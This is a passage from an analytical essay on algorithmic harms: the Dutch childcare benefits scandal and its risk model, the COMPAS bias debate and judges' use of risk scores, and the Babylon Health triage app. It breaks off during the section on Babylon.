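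Staff could then reject the whole claim over a small fault. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), the parliamentary committee that reported that year gave examples including a wrong date of birth, a wrong hourly rate, a missing signature, a child's missing name or address, and incomplete proof of payment.

Such a fault led to a large debt because officials and judges read the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid all their costs had no right to any benefit for that period. Article 26 of the general benefits act then required them to repay all of it. According to the University of Antwerp's account of the affair, the article barred the office from adjusting the debt to the size of the error, and the highest administrative court upheld this several times.

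Suppose a mother on a low income buys €10,417 of childcare in a year. The state pays 96%, or €10,000, and she owes the remaining €417. She pays all but €100 of her share. Because of that shortfall, she loses her right to the benefit and must repay the whole €10,000.

The office could also label her as having acted with intent or gross negligence. Parents with this label could not get a personal payment plan, so she would have to repay €10,000 at once. Amnesty, drawing on the 2020 parliamentary inquiry, says the office gave the label automatically to supposed fraudsters who owed more than €3,000 or had received more than €10,000 in a year. The mother's debt is over €3,000 only because the office demands the whole benefit back, and a debt of €100 would not have triggered the label.

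### Amnesty's case

Amnesty calls the use of the model racial profiling. The model treated foreign citizenship as a sign of risk, so a foreign parent got a higher risk score than a Dutch parent with an otherwise identical claim. Amnesty argues that choosing this indicator shows that the people behind the model thought foreigners were more likely to cheat. The government replied that the model only recorded whether a person was Dutch and did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. Amnesty answered that scoring people on whether they are Dutch is still scoring them by nationality.

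Amnesty found the same attitude in officials' manual work. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian claimants. They also called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

Poverty made the effects worse because parents on low incomes had received more benefit and so had more to repay. These parents often belonged to ethnic minorities, so Amnesty thinks the scandal can be understood only as a combination of discrimination by origin and by income.

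Its other main criticism is that nobody could check the model. Staff did not know the reasons for a score, parents could not challenge it, and the office had not assessed the model's effects on human rights before using it. The office did not complete a data protection assessment of the model until March 2021, eight months after shutting it down.

Amnesty asked for compensation specifically for discrimination, a legal ban on using nationality or ethnicity in risk scores for law enforcement, and a ban on self-learning algorithms in government decisions that affect people's rights. However, it called the model a small but important part of the scandal, one that had received too little attention, and also blamed harsh rules, rigid readings of the law and ruthless debt collection.

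### The case against the law and the courts

The parliamentary inquiry of 2020 called the treatment of the parents an unprecedented injustice and found that it had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised parliament for passing a law without an exception for hardship, the benefits office for applying it strictly, and the courts for agreeing for years that the law left the office no choice.

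Politicians also wanted the office to be tough. Around 2012 and 2013, the press reported that people living abroad, some of them Bulgarian, had fraudulently claimed Dutch benefits. The University of Antwerp puts the losses at about €10 million. According to Amnesty, the office then had to show that its new anti-fraud work paid for itself, which gave it a reason to recover as much money as possible whether or not its accusations were correct.

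Other parents came under suspicion without being selected by the model. A special fraud team looked for childcare businesses and childminding agencies that seemed to be helping parents cheat. Its members visited them, studied their customers and could advise colleagues to review the parents' benefits. In 2017 the National Ombudsman condemned the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. The 2024 committee found that officials had exchanged personal data freely in this work and had sometimes added a person's second nationality to a file. It had not investigated the officials' intentions, so it could not say whether they had discriminated on purpose.

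The harm also began before the model was first run in 2013. The government introduced harsher anti-fraud measures from 2011, and the compensation scheme covers benefits going back to 2005.

According to the University of Antwerp's account, automating a flawed process only magnifies its flaws. The account also suggests that the model learned its bias from people. If officials check foreigners more often, they find more mistakes among them, and a model trained on the results will predict that foreigners make more mistakes.

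That account also says that when the model flagged people, the office stopped their benefits without any human assessment. This is probably wrong, since reviewers later found a written report of a substantive assessment in 561 of 600 files on childcare claims that the model had selected. But the people who assessed the claims applied the same strict rules.

However, the 2024 inquiry committee said that the model lacked statistically relevant indicators, that nobody had corrected it for bias, and that its use had led to unequal treatment and stigma.

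### How many families the model selected

The model selected 20,022 people for checks on their childcare benefit between 2014 and 2019, according to *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which the benefits office published in January 2024. Their claims averaged €9,971 before the check. Staff stopped the benefit for 9,108 people, cut it for 5,764, left it unchanged for 6,728 and raised it for 1,753. These groups overlap because the model selected some people more than once. Staff labelled 2,023 people "intent or gross negligence".

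By January 2024 the model had selected 20,022 people, of whom the state had recognised 4,451 as victims of the scandal, some of them provisionally. By the end of 2025 the state had paid just over €1.7 billion in compensation, or about €40,400 per recognised parent, which implies roughly 42,000 recognised parents. People selected by the model therefore made up about one in ten recognised victims, or somewhat more if others among the 20,022 have been recognised since January 2024.

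The office has not published a similar count for the fraud team, for staff who picked files by hand or for other lists. The figure of 4,451 does not show that the model's selection caused the harm in each case, since the same parent may have come under suspicion in another way. It also leaves out 2013, for which the records are incomplete.

The total number of victims is also doubtful. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). The ministry did not expressly deny this, but said it could not give a number without reviewing every file again. If 20,000 of the 42,000 were not victims, and the model selected only real victims, the model's share would be about a fifth. It would exceed half only if there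 were fewer than about 9,000 real victims.

### Taking away the model

Even if the office had not used the model and had made no other checks in its place, most of the recognised victims would still have been harmed. More likely, the office would have chosen claims in some other way, as it already did. The mother who missed €100 would still owe €10,000 if staff had picked her file from a list, though a different parent might have escaped. The model mainly affected who was harmed, much as with England's exam grades, and the law determined how badly.

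The office also tested whether staff treated people selected by the model more harshly than others. It compared 600 childcare claims from people the model had selected with 600 that staff had chosen because the benefit was high, using files with similar outcomes in each group.

| Childcare claims in the sample | Selected by the model | Selected for a high benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Staff asked for evidence by letter | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 |
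| Staff sent a reminder when the reply was missing or incomplete | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Staff phoned the parent or another party | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 |
| Staff marked the parent for a manual check of every later change | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
| The state later recognised the parent as a victim | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |

The two groups fared much the same, except that the model's group was more likely to face checks on later changes. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers chose equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased benefits from each group, so they could not tell whether the model's selections led to a stopped benefit more often. They also did not judge whether any decision was right. The office's own staff examined the files, although two professors reviewed the method and the results.

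The model may also have done harm outside these checks. The office passed the model's scores to a team that assessed signs of fraud and helped to start investigations. Nobody has counted the parents affected. The consultancy PwC found in 2023 that sharing scores with partner agencies had not directly led the office to cut or stop benefits. On the available figures, the model is not a main cause.

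### Taking away the all-or-nothing rule

If the office had still used the model but had based the benefit on what the mother could prove, she would have been entitled to €9,904, which is 96% of the €10,317 that she and the state had together paid. She would have owed €96, roughly the €100 she missed. She would also have avoided the label and could have repaid the money without losing her home. By the test for a main cause, the all-or-nothing rule accounts for 99% of her debt.

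The rule cannot explain every case. The reviewers looked at 100 of the childcare benefits that staff had stopped after the model selected the claim. Staff had written to the parents in 92 of these cases, and 88 had sent no reply or an incomplete one. A rule that counted partial evidence would have helped parents who sent some of their papers, but not those who sent nothing.

The lack of a reminder mattered more for parents who sent nothing. The law required the office to send one and wait before it stopped a benefit, but staff sent only six reminders to those 88 parents. Across all the model's selections, 6,332 of the 9,108 people who lost their childcare benefit had received a first letter but no reminder. Some teams unlawfully sent the reminder and stopped the benefit at the same time. The parents' first complaint, that the office would not listen, was in a sense right.

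Few parents objected formally, but those who did often succeeded. In the sample of 600 claims selected by the model, staff accepted 46 of 67 objections or requests for review.

The all-or-nothing rule is probably the main cause of the large debts, and the missing reminders made them worse. Nobody can calculate exactly how much of the debt the rule caused, because the office has not said how many parents lost their benefit over a small fault and how many never replied.

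### Why selection by nationality is a separate wrong

The test measures how much harm a failure caused, but not whether the harm fell on people unfairly. According to the benefits office's *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, about 4,000 of the people the model selected for childcare checks, or 21%, were not Dutch citizens, compared with 4% of all recipients. If the model had selected non-citizens in proportion to their numbers, it would have selected about 800.

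Foreigners who live in the Netherlands lawfully have the same right to childcare benefit as Dutch parents if they work or study. A foreign parent and a Dutch parent with identical claims should therefore be equally likely to be checked, especially when a check could lead to ruin. Treating them differently would be wrong even if foreigners made more mistakes on average, because the individual parent did not make those mistakes. The office also wronged people whose claims were correct, because it delayed the first payment on new claims while it checked them.

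In 2020 the data protection authority ruled that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory, because the office had less intrusive ways to select claims. According to the University of Antwerp, the authority had tested the model on two fictional claimants who differed only in nationality, and the model gave the foreign one a higher risk.

The office replied in 2022 that most selected people would have been selected even if one of their characteristics had been different. Only 23% of those selected had a partner, compared with 86% of all recipients, and their average income was under €15,000, compared with more than €38,000. Both findings can be true, because a higher score changes the outcome only for people near the cut-off.

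Removing nationality from the risk model was not enough to make the selection equal. The office had dropped the indicator by 2019, but in one month of that year, non-Dutch people still made up 21% of the thousand claimants with the highest scores. Other indicators partly took its place. One was the age of a person's citizen service number, which shows how long they have been registered in the Netherlands. Half of the selected people had held theirs for two years or less, while the median for all recipients was 28 years.

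### Which remedies came first

The law's main fault was corrected first. On 23 October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law and allowed the office to set benefits in proportion to what parents had paid. In 2020 parliament added a hardship clause to the general benefits act. The mother in the example would now owe about €100.

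The model last ran in November 2019, a month after the ruling, and the office shut it down permanently in July 2020 because it broke data protection law. The main cause was therefore gone before the cabinet resigned and Amnesty published its report. The law changed after the first public outcry, which was about harsh treatment, and the change did not depend on the later outcry about algorithms.

Limits on the use of nationality took longer. According to Computable, the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021, partly for keeping data on Dutch citizens' second nationalities that it should have deleted in January 2014. The model recorded only whether people were Dutch, so it did not distinguish dual citizens from other Dutch people. The fine enforced existing privacy law and did not introduce the ban on nationality in risk scores that Amnesty had asked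 for.

The benefits office still thinks it needs a way to choose which claims to check by hand, because it cannot check them all. In 2024 it was testing a new model for housing benefit and preparing assessments of the model's effects on privacy and human rights. That October, Stultiens (2024) reminded the prime minister of the inquiry's conclusion that a similar scandal could happen again tomorrow (*Vragen van het lid Stultiens (GroenLinks-PvdA) aan de Minister-President*).

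Compensation has been the slowest part of the response. In December 2020, five days after the first inquiry reported, the government promised every wronged parent at least €30,000. More than 69,000 people applied, and the recovery agency finished nearly all the main assessments by the end of 2025. Around 60% of recognised parents received exactly the minimum. The payments do not settle Amnesty's separate demand over discrimination. In December 2024 the office had still not decided whether to compensate people for the use of the model.

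The flat payment was generous, but it may have slowed help for those harmed most. According to Hart van Nederland, NRC found that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings that the ministry was recognising too many people as victims, and that this delayed help for real victims. The government does not plan to recover the money.

Parents whose losses were greater than their first payment can claim more. The government's progress letter on the recovery operation, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), describes a new online route for these claims, MijnHerstel. Parents can instead use a foundation that works out the damage from their own story. Four in five choose the foundation, although the online route usually produces an offer in a month and the foundation takes about three times as long, according to Dagblad010's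 *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). In September 2026 the foundation was completing about 300 claims a month, but needed to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027.

In October the government sent parliament a bill to clarify the steps, deadlines and support for parents (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*). *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (Dagblad010, 2026) reports that the government is still likely to miss its target and that a year's delay would cost about €200 million. Some parents are already claiming penalty payments from the state because it is taking too long.

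## Criminal risk scores: unequal error rates or judges' use of the scores

The Dutch risk model came to public attention late and turned out to be a small part of the harm, whereas in American criminal courts, complaints focused on the risk score from the start. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can wait for trial at home. The judge may require cash bail, and defendants who cannot raise the money stay in jail. After a conviction, a judge chooses the sentence. Many courts give judges a risk score for one or both decisions.

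In 2016 reporters found that a widely used score wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders about twice as often as white ones. The debate that followed was mostly about the score's errors. There is far less research on how judges use such scores, although judges decide who goes to jail.

### ProPublica's study of COMPAS

Northpointe, a private company, sold COMPAS, a set of scores that rate defendants as low, medium or high risk. The scores come from 137 questions that defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Examples include whether a parent ever went to prison and how often the defendant got into fights at school. None of the questions is about race. Northpointe kept the exact calculation secret.

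For *Machine Bias*, a ProPublica news investigation, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) collected the COMPAS scores that Broward County, Florida, had on file for just over 7,000 defendants from 2013 and 2014. They then looked up which of these defendants faced new charges within two years.

| Error | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 23.5% | 44.9% |
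| Rated lower risk, among those who did reoffend | 47.7% | 28.0% |

After the reporters allowed for criminal history, later offences, age and sex, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score for future crime of any kind, and 77% more likely for violent crime.

The article opened with two people accused of petty theft. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter worth $80, and COMPAS rated her high risk. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools after serving five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and COMPAS rated him low risk. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for a warehouse burglary.

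The reporters also found that the score predicted poorly for everybody. Of the people it marked as likely to reoffend, 61% did, counting offences as minor as driving with an expired licence. Of those it marked as likely to commit a violent crime, only 20% did. The reporters cited a 2013 review of 19 American risk tools, which found that in most cases only one or two studies had examined a tool's validity, and that the people who built the tool had often done those studies themselves. Wisconsin had used COMPAS throughout its prison system since 2012 and had not finished checking whether it worked there. But the article's subtitle and the dispute were both about bias, much as Raji and colleagues would have predicted.

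### The rebuttal

In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reanalysed ProPublica's data on 5,278 Black and white defendants. They used the standard method for detecting bias in educational and psychological tests, which checks whether a given score means the same thing for each group.

| COMPAS rating | White defendants rearrested | Black defendants rearrested |
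|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

They found no bias by this test. The score also ranked people about equally well in each group. When a defendant who was later rearrested was paired with one who was not, the rearrested defendant had the higher score in 69% of pairs of white defendants and 70% of pairs of Black defendants. They argued that Black defendants had higher scores on average because the police rearrested 52% of them, compared with 39% of white defendants.

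Some of their other objections were weaker. They complained that ProPublica had counted medium-risk defendants as flagged, and said researchers should also try counting only high-risk ones. Doing so sharply cut the false positive rates, to 5% for white defendants and 14% for Black defendants, but the rate for Black defendants was now nearly three times the rate for white defendants.

They also said that ProPublica should not have tested these scales on people awaiting trial, because Northpointe had designed them for people on probation or parole. But Broward County was using the scales on that same group, so the objection, if right, is a reason to doubt the county's practice as well as the study.

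The rebuttal's figures on violent crime are more favourable to COMPAS than ProPublica's. In its sample, 26% of people rated medium risk for violence and 45% of those rated high risk were rearrested for a violent offence within two years. The rate for both groups combined must lie between those figures, above ProPublica's 20%, so the two analyses must have counted different defendants or different arrests. Even in the rebuttal's sample, more than half of the people rated high risk were not rearrested for a violent offence in that time.

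### How both could be right

Suppose there are two groups of 100 people. In the first group 50 people will reoffend, and in the second 20 will. A tool catches 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 30 | 12 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 50 | 20 |
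| People flagged who do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| People who do not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 20/50 = 40% | 8/80 = 10% |

A flag predicts reoffending equally well in both groups, which is roughly what the rebuttal showed for COMPAS. But people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, which is the kind of gap ProPublica found.

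In general, if *r* is the share of a group who reoffend, *c* the share of reoffenders the tool catches and *a* the share of its flags that are right, then

false positive rate = *r* / (1 − *r*) × *c* × (1 − *a*) / *a*.

If two groups have the same *c* and *a* but different *r*, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

Making the rates equal by lowering the first group's to 10% would allow the tool to wrongly flag only five people in that group. If its flags were still right 60% of the time, it would catch only seven or eight of the group's 50 reoffenders. If it still caught 30, its flags would be right 86% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second, so a judge would have to read the same flag differently depending on the defendant's group. A law that requires a bias audit therefore has to specify which kind of equality the auditor should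 check.

In Broward County, all three quantities differed between Black and white defendants. With medium and high ratings counted as flags, COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and 50% of white ones, which widened the gap in false positive rates. Its flags were correct for 65% of the Black defendants flagged and 59% of the white ones, which narrowed the gap. If only the rearrest rates had differed, the Black false positive rate would have been about 1.7 times the white one. It was 1.9 times the white one in the rebuttal's own figures.

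### Arrests as a stand-in for crimes

Both sides counted arrests or charges, because nobody has a record of every crime. Suppose two groups of 100 people each include 40 who commit a new crime, and the police arrest 30 of them in the first group but only 15 in the second. In the records, the first group looks twice as dangerous. A tool trained on those records will give the first group higher scores, and it will pass the rebuttal's test because the scores match the arrests.

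Flores and colleagues acknowledged that differences in rearrest rates reflect the criminal justice system as well as defendants' behaviour. They did not think this made the score biased, which is fair if the only question is whether COMPAS predicts arrests. But a judge who jails someone to prevent crime needs to know how likely that person is to commit one, and the Broward data cannot show how much of the gap between the 52% and 39% rearrest rates came from police decisions about where and whom to arrest.

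### What judges did with the scores

A risk score harms a defendant only if someone acts on it. ProPublica's clearest example was Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in the county jail. The judge saw that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violence, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. He later cut this to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without the score. By his account, he had added twelve months to the deal, six of them because of the score.

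Larger studies show that judges only partly follow risk scores. Kentucky made a risk score mandatory in bail decisions in 2011, and the law professor Megan Stevenson studied the effects. In the following months, the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). By early 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared because judges were returning to their old habits. Green and Chen (2019) note in *Disparate Interactions* that the tool recommended release without payment for 90% of defendants, but the actual rate reached only 35%. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities.

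Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s. One purpose was to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent crimes out of prison. ProPublica reported that supporters believed this had worked because judges using the scores sent nearly half of such defendants to alternatives to prison in 2014. But that figure does not show how many would have avoided prison without the scores.

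*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) first compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off for a recommended alternative to prison. These people were nearly alike, so any difference in their sentences was probably due to the recommendation. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score clearly influenced judges, although they still locked up more than half of the people recommended for an alternative.

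The researchers then compared offenders the scheme covered with those it did not, before and after it began. Total imprisonment for nonviolent crime did not change, because longer sentences for people with high scores cancelled out shorter ones for people with low scores. The researchers found no robust evidence that people reoffended less. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

Part of the explanation is that judges did not always follow the tool's recommendations for young defendants. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young defendants get high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. The scheme raised young defendants' chance of going to jail or prison by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points.

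Statewide, the study found no effect on racial disparities, though it could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. Disparities did grow in the courts that relied on the scores most, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. Correcting the scores would have removed only the first cause.

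Risk scores may help protect judges from blame. Judges can face political attacks when someone they release commits a serious crime, but they seldom do for jailing someone needlessly. In Virginia, sentences for sex offenders fell after the tool arrived, although lawmakers had designed it to allow only longer ones. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have made leniency safer for judges. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright reports evidence consistent with this from bail courts where judges received a recommendation in only some cases. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases.

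Judges can also use scores to justify punitive decisions. Those interviewed for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), who sat in four large criminal courts, did this by citing scores selectively in bail hearings. This is hard to see in statistics on scores alone, since a judge can mention a high score and ignore a low one.

### Whether judges improve on the score

The usual argument for leaving the decision to a judge is that the judge knows things the tool does not. This is hard to test because the records do not show whether detained people would have missed a court date or been arrested for a new crime if released.

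*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) gets around this using 37,855 bail cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The court assigned cases to its 62 judges according to who was on shift, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants at a given time. Some judges released nearly everyone, and their cases show how the people whom stricter judges detained would probably have behaved. The researchers could then compare each judge's results with those the algorithm would have had if it had released the same share of defendants.

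"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" estimates that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that 69% did worse than releasing people at random. On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before trial, by 2.4 percentage points. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm and generally had smaller racial disparities. In a survey, these judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and what a defendant could afford, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

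The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. A judge who heard both lawyers might have done better. The objection from Virginia that judges may have good reasons to override a score matters less here, because the law in that city allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only violent arrests.

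Green and Chen tested how a risk score changes people's judgement. They recruited 554 members of the public online and asked each to estimate how likely 25 real defendants were to miss court or be arrested if released. Participants who saw a risk score had a false positive rate of 14.8%, compared with 17.7% for those who did not. The score alone had a lower rate than either group, at 10.1%.

The participants also used the score unevenly. When it was higher than their own estimates would have been, it pulled their estimates towards it 26% more strongly if the defendant was Black. They also estimated a higher risk than the score did in 30% of cases with Black defendants and 22% of cases with white ones. This was partly because they reacted to prior convictions, which the score had already counted. The resulting difference was small, roughly one percentage point of extra estimated risk, and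 the participants were not judges.

### Two trials in real courts

Researchers have run randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that uses only a defendant's age and criminal history. Chance decides which cases come with a score, so any difference in outcomes should be due to the score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analysed the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Showing the judge the PSA did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and the tool alone did worse than the judge. This conflicts with the results from the mid-Atlantic city, where the court used a different, locally built tool.

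The newest trial took place in four Utah counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests in which judges decided from a file, without a hearing. Judges allowed release without cash bail in about 18% of cases when they had no score and 24% when they had one. The tool recommended release without cash bail in roughly two thirds of cases, but judges who saw that recommendation still demanded cash bail 72% of the time.

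About 16% of defendants in the group without scores were rearrested within two years, compared with 17% in the group with scores, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So the score made judges somewhat more lenient, without a clear increase in new arrests. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the PSA's development, partly funded the trial.

### Which failure did most of the harm

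If the harm is that courts lock up people who would not have reoffended, the Broward dispute can't be used to measure it, because neither side studied who went to jail as a result of a score. The mid-Atlantic study allows a rough estimate for bail. Its judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released missed court or were rearrested. The researchers estimate the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone.

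| Per 100 defendants | Judges' actual decisions | Algorithm, same number released | Everyone released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 83 | 83 | 100 |
| Released, then missed court or rearrested | 13.2 | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| Detained, but would have done neither | 15.5 | 13.5 | 0 |

These figures are approximate, and 14.7 could be off by about two in either direction. If the judges had followed the algorithm exactly, needless detentions would have fallen from 15.5 to 13.5, or about 13%, so bad overrides don't meet the test for a main cause. Unequal errors don't meet it either, because judges who detained as many people using a score that spread its mistakes evenly between Black and white defendants would still have left 17 people in jail.

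Low accuracy is a stronger candidate for the failure that mattered, but a failure has to be something somebody could have done differently, and low accuracy mostly was not. Perfect predictions would have prevented most needless detentions, but no one knows how to make them. The mid-Atlantic city's simple score predicted misconduct almost as well as a much more complex machine-learning model. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac built their own tool to see whether the state's was unusually poor, and found that even under ideal conditions predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending.

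The decision to detain so many people does pass the test. The city held 17 of every 100 defendants, some of them because they could not pay bail, and by this estimate that prevented one or two missed court dates or arrests per 100 defendants. Releasing everyone would have ended the needless detentions but allowed those missed court dates or arrests. Some of the extra arrests might have been for serious crimes, so a legislature could reasonably decide to keep detaining a few people. The law must set how many defendants a court may hold to prevent one crime, and a risk score cannot determine that number.

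This estimate covers one city and only the period before trial. At sentencing, courts also punish people for what they have done, so a prison term can be justified even if the person would not have reoffended. The unequal errors are also wrong in themselves, as with nationality in the Dutch model. A Black defendant who will never reoffend has good reason to object to being twice as likely as a white one to get a bad score, even if the judge ignores it.

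### The defence that judges alone may do worse

Flores and colleagues worried mainly that policymakers would wrongly conclude that risk scores were worse than the existing system, which would stall sentencing reform. They did not endorse COMPAS or the use of risk scores in sentencing, but they cited decades of research in which statistical tools predicted reoffending better than professional judgement did. They also argued that Black Americans had the most to gain from any reform that reduced imprisonment.

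Later evidence gives this defence some support. In Utah the score reduced the use of cash bail, so removing it would probably have put more people at risk of staying in jail. But the benefits have been much smaller than simulations suggested. One simulation that Stevenson and Doleac cite found that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population, if it made the bail decisions itself. Courts have left those decisions to judges, who have often ignored the algorithms' recommendations.

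Results have also varied by place. According to an opinion piece in The Hill, risk scores contributed to a dramatic fall in pretrial detention in New Jersey, while detention rose in Lucas County, Ohio, after the county adopted a risk score. The Center for Justice Innovation's *Less Jail, More Safety?* (2026) later studied reforms in Lucas County and New Orleans that did reduce the use of jail, and concluded that such reforms can strengthen public safety. The reforms included both a risk score and programmes that sent people to treatment instead of jail, so the score's contribution is unclear.

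### What the outcry changed

The dispute over COMPAS helped create a field of research. Green and Chen say concerns like ProPublica's prompted computer scientists to study which measures of fairness are incompatible and to design algorithms that reduce bias. This was useful because in 2016 few people outside statistics knew that two reasonable definitions of fairness could conflict.

The controversy over risk scores also complicated bail reform. Many reformers had hoped to replace cash bail with the scores, and California passed a law in 2018 to do that. The bail industry opposed the law because it would have put bail companies out of business, and some civil rights groups opposed it because they distrusted the scores. Voters rejected the law in November 2020, which kept cash bail in place.

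Judges' use of the scores got much less attention. *Man and machine* (2026), a review published almost ten years after ProPublica's article, still described the Dane County experiment as the first randomised field trial of risk scores and judicial decisions.

Risk scores still leave out how bail or detention changes what a person does. Economists have studied those effects, but the scores estimate only how likely someone is to be rearrested if released. Imai and colleagues point out that some people would be rearrested with or without cash bail, and that bail may make others more likely to reoffend. They propose that courts use scores that compare the likely outcomes of each decision, but they have not built one for any court.

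## Health triage apps: wrong advice or missing tests

Reporters could check COMPAS scores against arrest records, but nobody keeps comparable records for health triage apps, which ask people about their symptoms and advise them where to seek care. If an app tells a man who is having a heart attack to rest at home, he may die without anyone connecting his death to the advice.

The best-known British case is Babylon Health, a London company whose app reached National Health Service (NHS) patients in 2017. The company collapsed in 2023. From 2017, David Watkins, an NHS cancer specialist, posted examples of the app missing obvious emergencies. Other critics attacked the company's claims, its effect on ordinary doctors' practices and its supporters in government. Nobody established that the app had harmed a patient, but there was no published study designed to find out.

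### How the app chose its advice

Babylon's first version followed fixed rules, which *Sorting out symptoms* (Middleton, Butt and colleagues, 2016) describes in detail. Users picked a part of the body and answered 10 to 12 multiple-choice questions. Doctors had marked some answers, such as chest pain with shortness of breath, as red flags that led straight to A&E (a hospital emergency department). Other answers added or subtracted points, and the total determined whether the app recommended a GP (a family doctor), a pharmacist or care at home.

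According to *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018), Babylon moved in 2018 to a model that estimated how likely each disease was from a user's answers. Medical experts linked diseases, symptoms and risk factors in the model, and estimated how often each disease causes each symptom. The program recommended the advice with the least expected harm, with a penalty for being too cautious.

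Suppose a user's answers leave a 2% chance of a heart attack and a 98% chance of a pulled muscle. If staying at home with a heart attack counts as 100 units of harm and a needless trip to A&E counts as 1, the expected harm is 2 for staying at home and 0.98 for going to A&E, so the program recommends A&E. If the chance of a heart attack is only 0.5%, the expected harms are 0.5 and 0.995, so the program recommends staying at home. Babylon also kept red-flag rules that overrode the calculation, so that people with symptoms needing urgent treatment would get safe advice whatever the cause.

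### How it reached NHS patients

Babylon's app had two main routes into the NHS. One was "NHS 111 powered by Babylon", an app piloted in north London as an alternative to the NHS 111 telephone line for urgent advice. The other was GP at Hand, a single practice in west London that offered video consultations through Babylon's app. NHS England's *GP at Hand* fact sheet explains that the practice worked under an ordinary GP contract, and that national policy let any practice accept patients from outside its area. Anyone who lived or worked near one of its clinics could leave their GP and join. By May 2019 almost 50,000 people had registered, and as few as 5% of them lived in the practice's home borough, according to Digital Health's *Funding model for GP at Hand ‘not appropriate’, Ipsos Mori review finds* (2019).

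### The complaints

Watkins posted his tests on Twitter, at first under the name Dr Murphy. In one, he posed as a 67-year-old smoker with central chest pain, and the app suggested gastritis or a sickle cell crisis, according to MedCity News. In another, he described a 59-year-old female smoker with sudden chest pain and nausea, and the app suggested depression or a panic attack. When he changed only the patient's sex to male, the app added serious heart problems and advised going to A&E or calling an ambulance, as Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* reported in 2019.

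The red-flag rules should have caught the first case, so presumably a rule was missing or the app misread the symptoms. The second could have come from the model's probabilities. If the model treated heart attacks as rarer among women, it would give a woman a lower estimate than a man with identical symptoms, and near the cut-off that would change the advice. Outsiders could not check this because Babylon did not publish those probabilities.

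Watkins told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that he asked Babylon and the regulators for a meeting in May 2018 and got no acknowledgement. In February 2019 he wrote to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, and it replied that August. In February 2020 he gave up his anonymity and appeared on the BBC. Babylon called him a troll, but admitted that 20 of his roughly 2,400 tests had exposed "genuine errors" and said it had corrected them. Because Watkins was looking for faults rather than sampling patients, that error rate of under 1% doesn't measure how often the app failed real users.

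The second complaint was about Babylon's claim, made in June 2018 at an event in the Royal College of Physicians, that its AI could diagnose common diseases as well as doctors could. The company reported a score of 81% on questions from the exam that trainee GPs must pass. The British Medical Association and two royal colleges, including the event's host, questioned the claim.

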